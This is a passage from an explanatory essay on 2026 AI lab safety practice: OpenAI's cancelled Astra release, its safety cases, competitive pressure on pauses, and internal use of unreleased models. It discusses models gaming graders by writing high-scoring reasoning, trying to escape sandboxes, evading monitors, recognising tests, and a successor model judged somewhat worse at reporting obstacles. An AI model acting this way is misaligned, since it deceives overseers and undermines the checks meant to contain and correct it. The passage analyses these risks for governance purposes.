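The rule about graders prevents a problem like the goblin reward. If a grader scores the reasoning as well as the result, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make that reasoning weaker evidence.

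A safety case for a training run might argue that the model will rarely try to leave its sandbox, that the sandbox will usually contain it, and that monitors will catch most of what gets out. If each safeguard had a failure rate of one in 100 (an invented figure) and the failures were independent, serious trouble would occur once in a million runs. But as with a network and its monitor in an aircraft, the failures may not be independent, because a model skilled enough to get through a sandbox may also be harder to monitor. Developers also have to use tests to estimate how often the model will try to leave, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

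Evidence about a model's behaviour also goes out of date quickly during training, as Tesla's test miles do after each retraining. About 300 tests without an escape attempt would support an attempt rate below one in 100, but only for the version tested. Evidence about a sandbox, which is ordinary software, stays valid longer.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The September guidelines also didn't cover deployment. By 18 November, however, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the new processes that slowed its releases. It also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to the public, though OpenAI itself still decided whether a model passed.

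### Pausing while rivals release

OpenAI introduced these checks in a market where the lead had been changing often. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into an index of AI capability. On that index, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and leaders kept it for a median of about seven weeks. The September pause lasted a little over a fifth of that time. The 50 days between GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation and its replacement were about as long as a typical lead. The count shows that a company risks losing its lead if it waits two months for a repair. It ends before the Hugging Face break-in, so it can't show whether the later delays slowed the industry.

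OpenAI accepted that risk when it cancelled the release on the same day that Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5, one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI claimed that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Voluntary checks can therefore determine when a company releases a model, even under competition, at least when the delay is only weeks.

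In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a voluntary pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. This supports Amodei's earlier prediction that competition would prevent a company without a lead from slowing down. But Anthropic still delayed some work without the pledge. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), it told Axios that it had postponed a stage of pre-training, the first and broadest part of a model's training, to strengthen safety. Companies seem willing to accept some delays, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has shown that it would stop for a year while its rivals continued.

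A company under pressure can also lower its standard instead of waiting. OpenAI decided how much worse GPT-6.2 Astra could be at reporting obstacles and still pass, while in Tesla's case the Dutch authority ran its own tests and could refuse approval. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) praised OpenAI's decision to scrap that model but argued that a private company shouldn't be responsible for making it. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, but it doesn't seek to impose requirements on developers. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

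According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that enforcing safety standards required international coordination. On 22 November he called for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers had reliable ways to control them.

A company that delays a model's release may still use the model internally. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some of their next models were harder to control in internal tests and might never be released. One option under discussion was to keep such models inside the laboratories. The AI Futures Project had argued in 2025 that laboratories could adopt their own newest models with almost no obstacles. That is no longer quite true of OpenAI. In September it stopped its most capable models from using tools internally, and it now requires a model to pass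 an alignment evaluation before employees can use it. A rule that covered only public releases would still let a company use an unreleased model to help build the next one.
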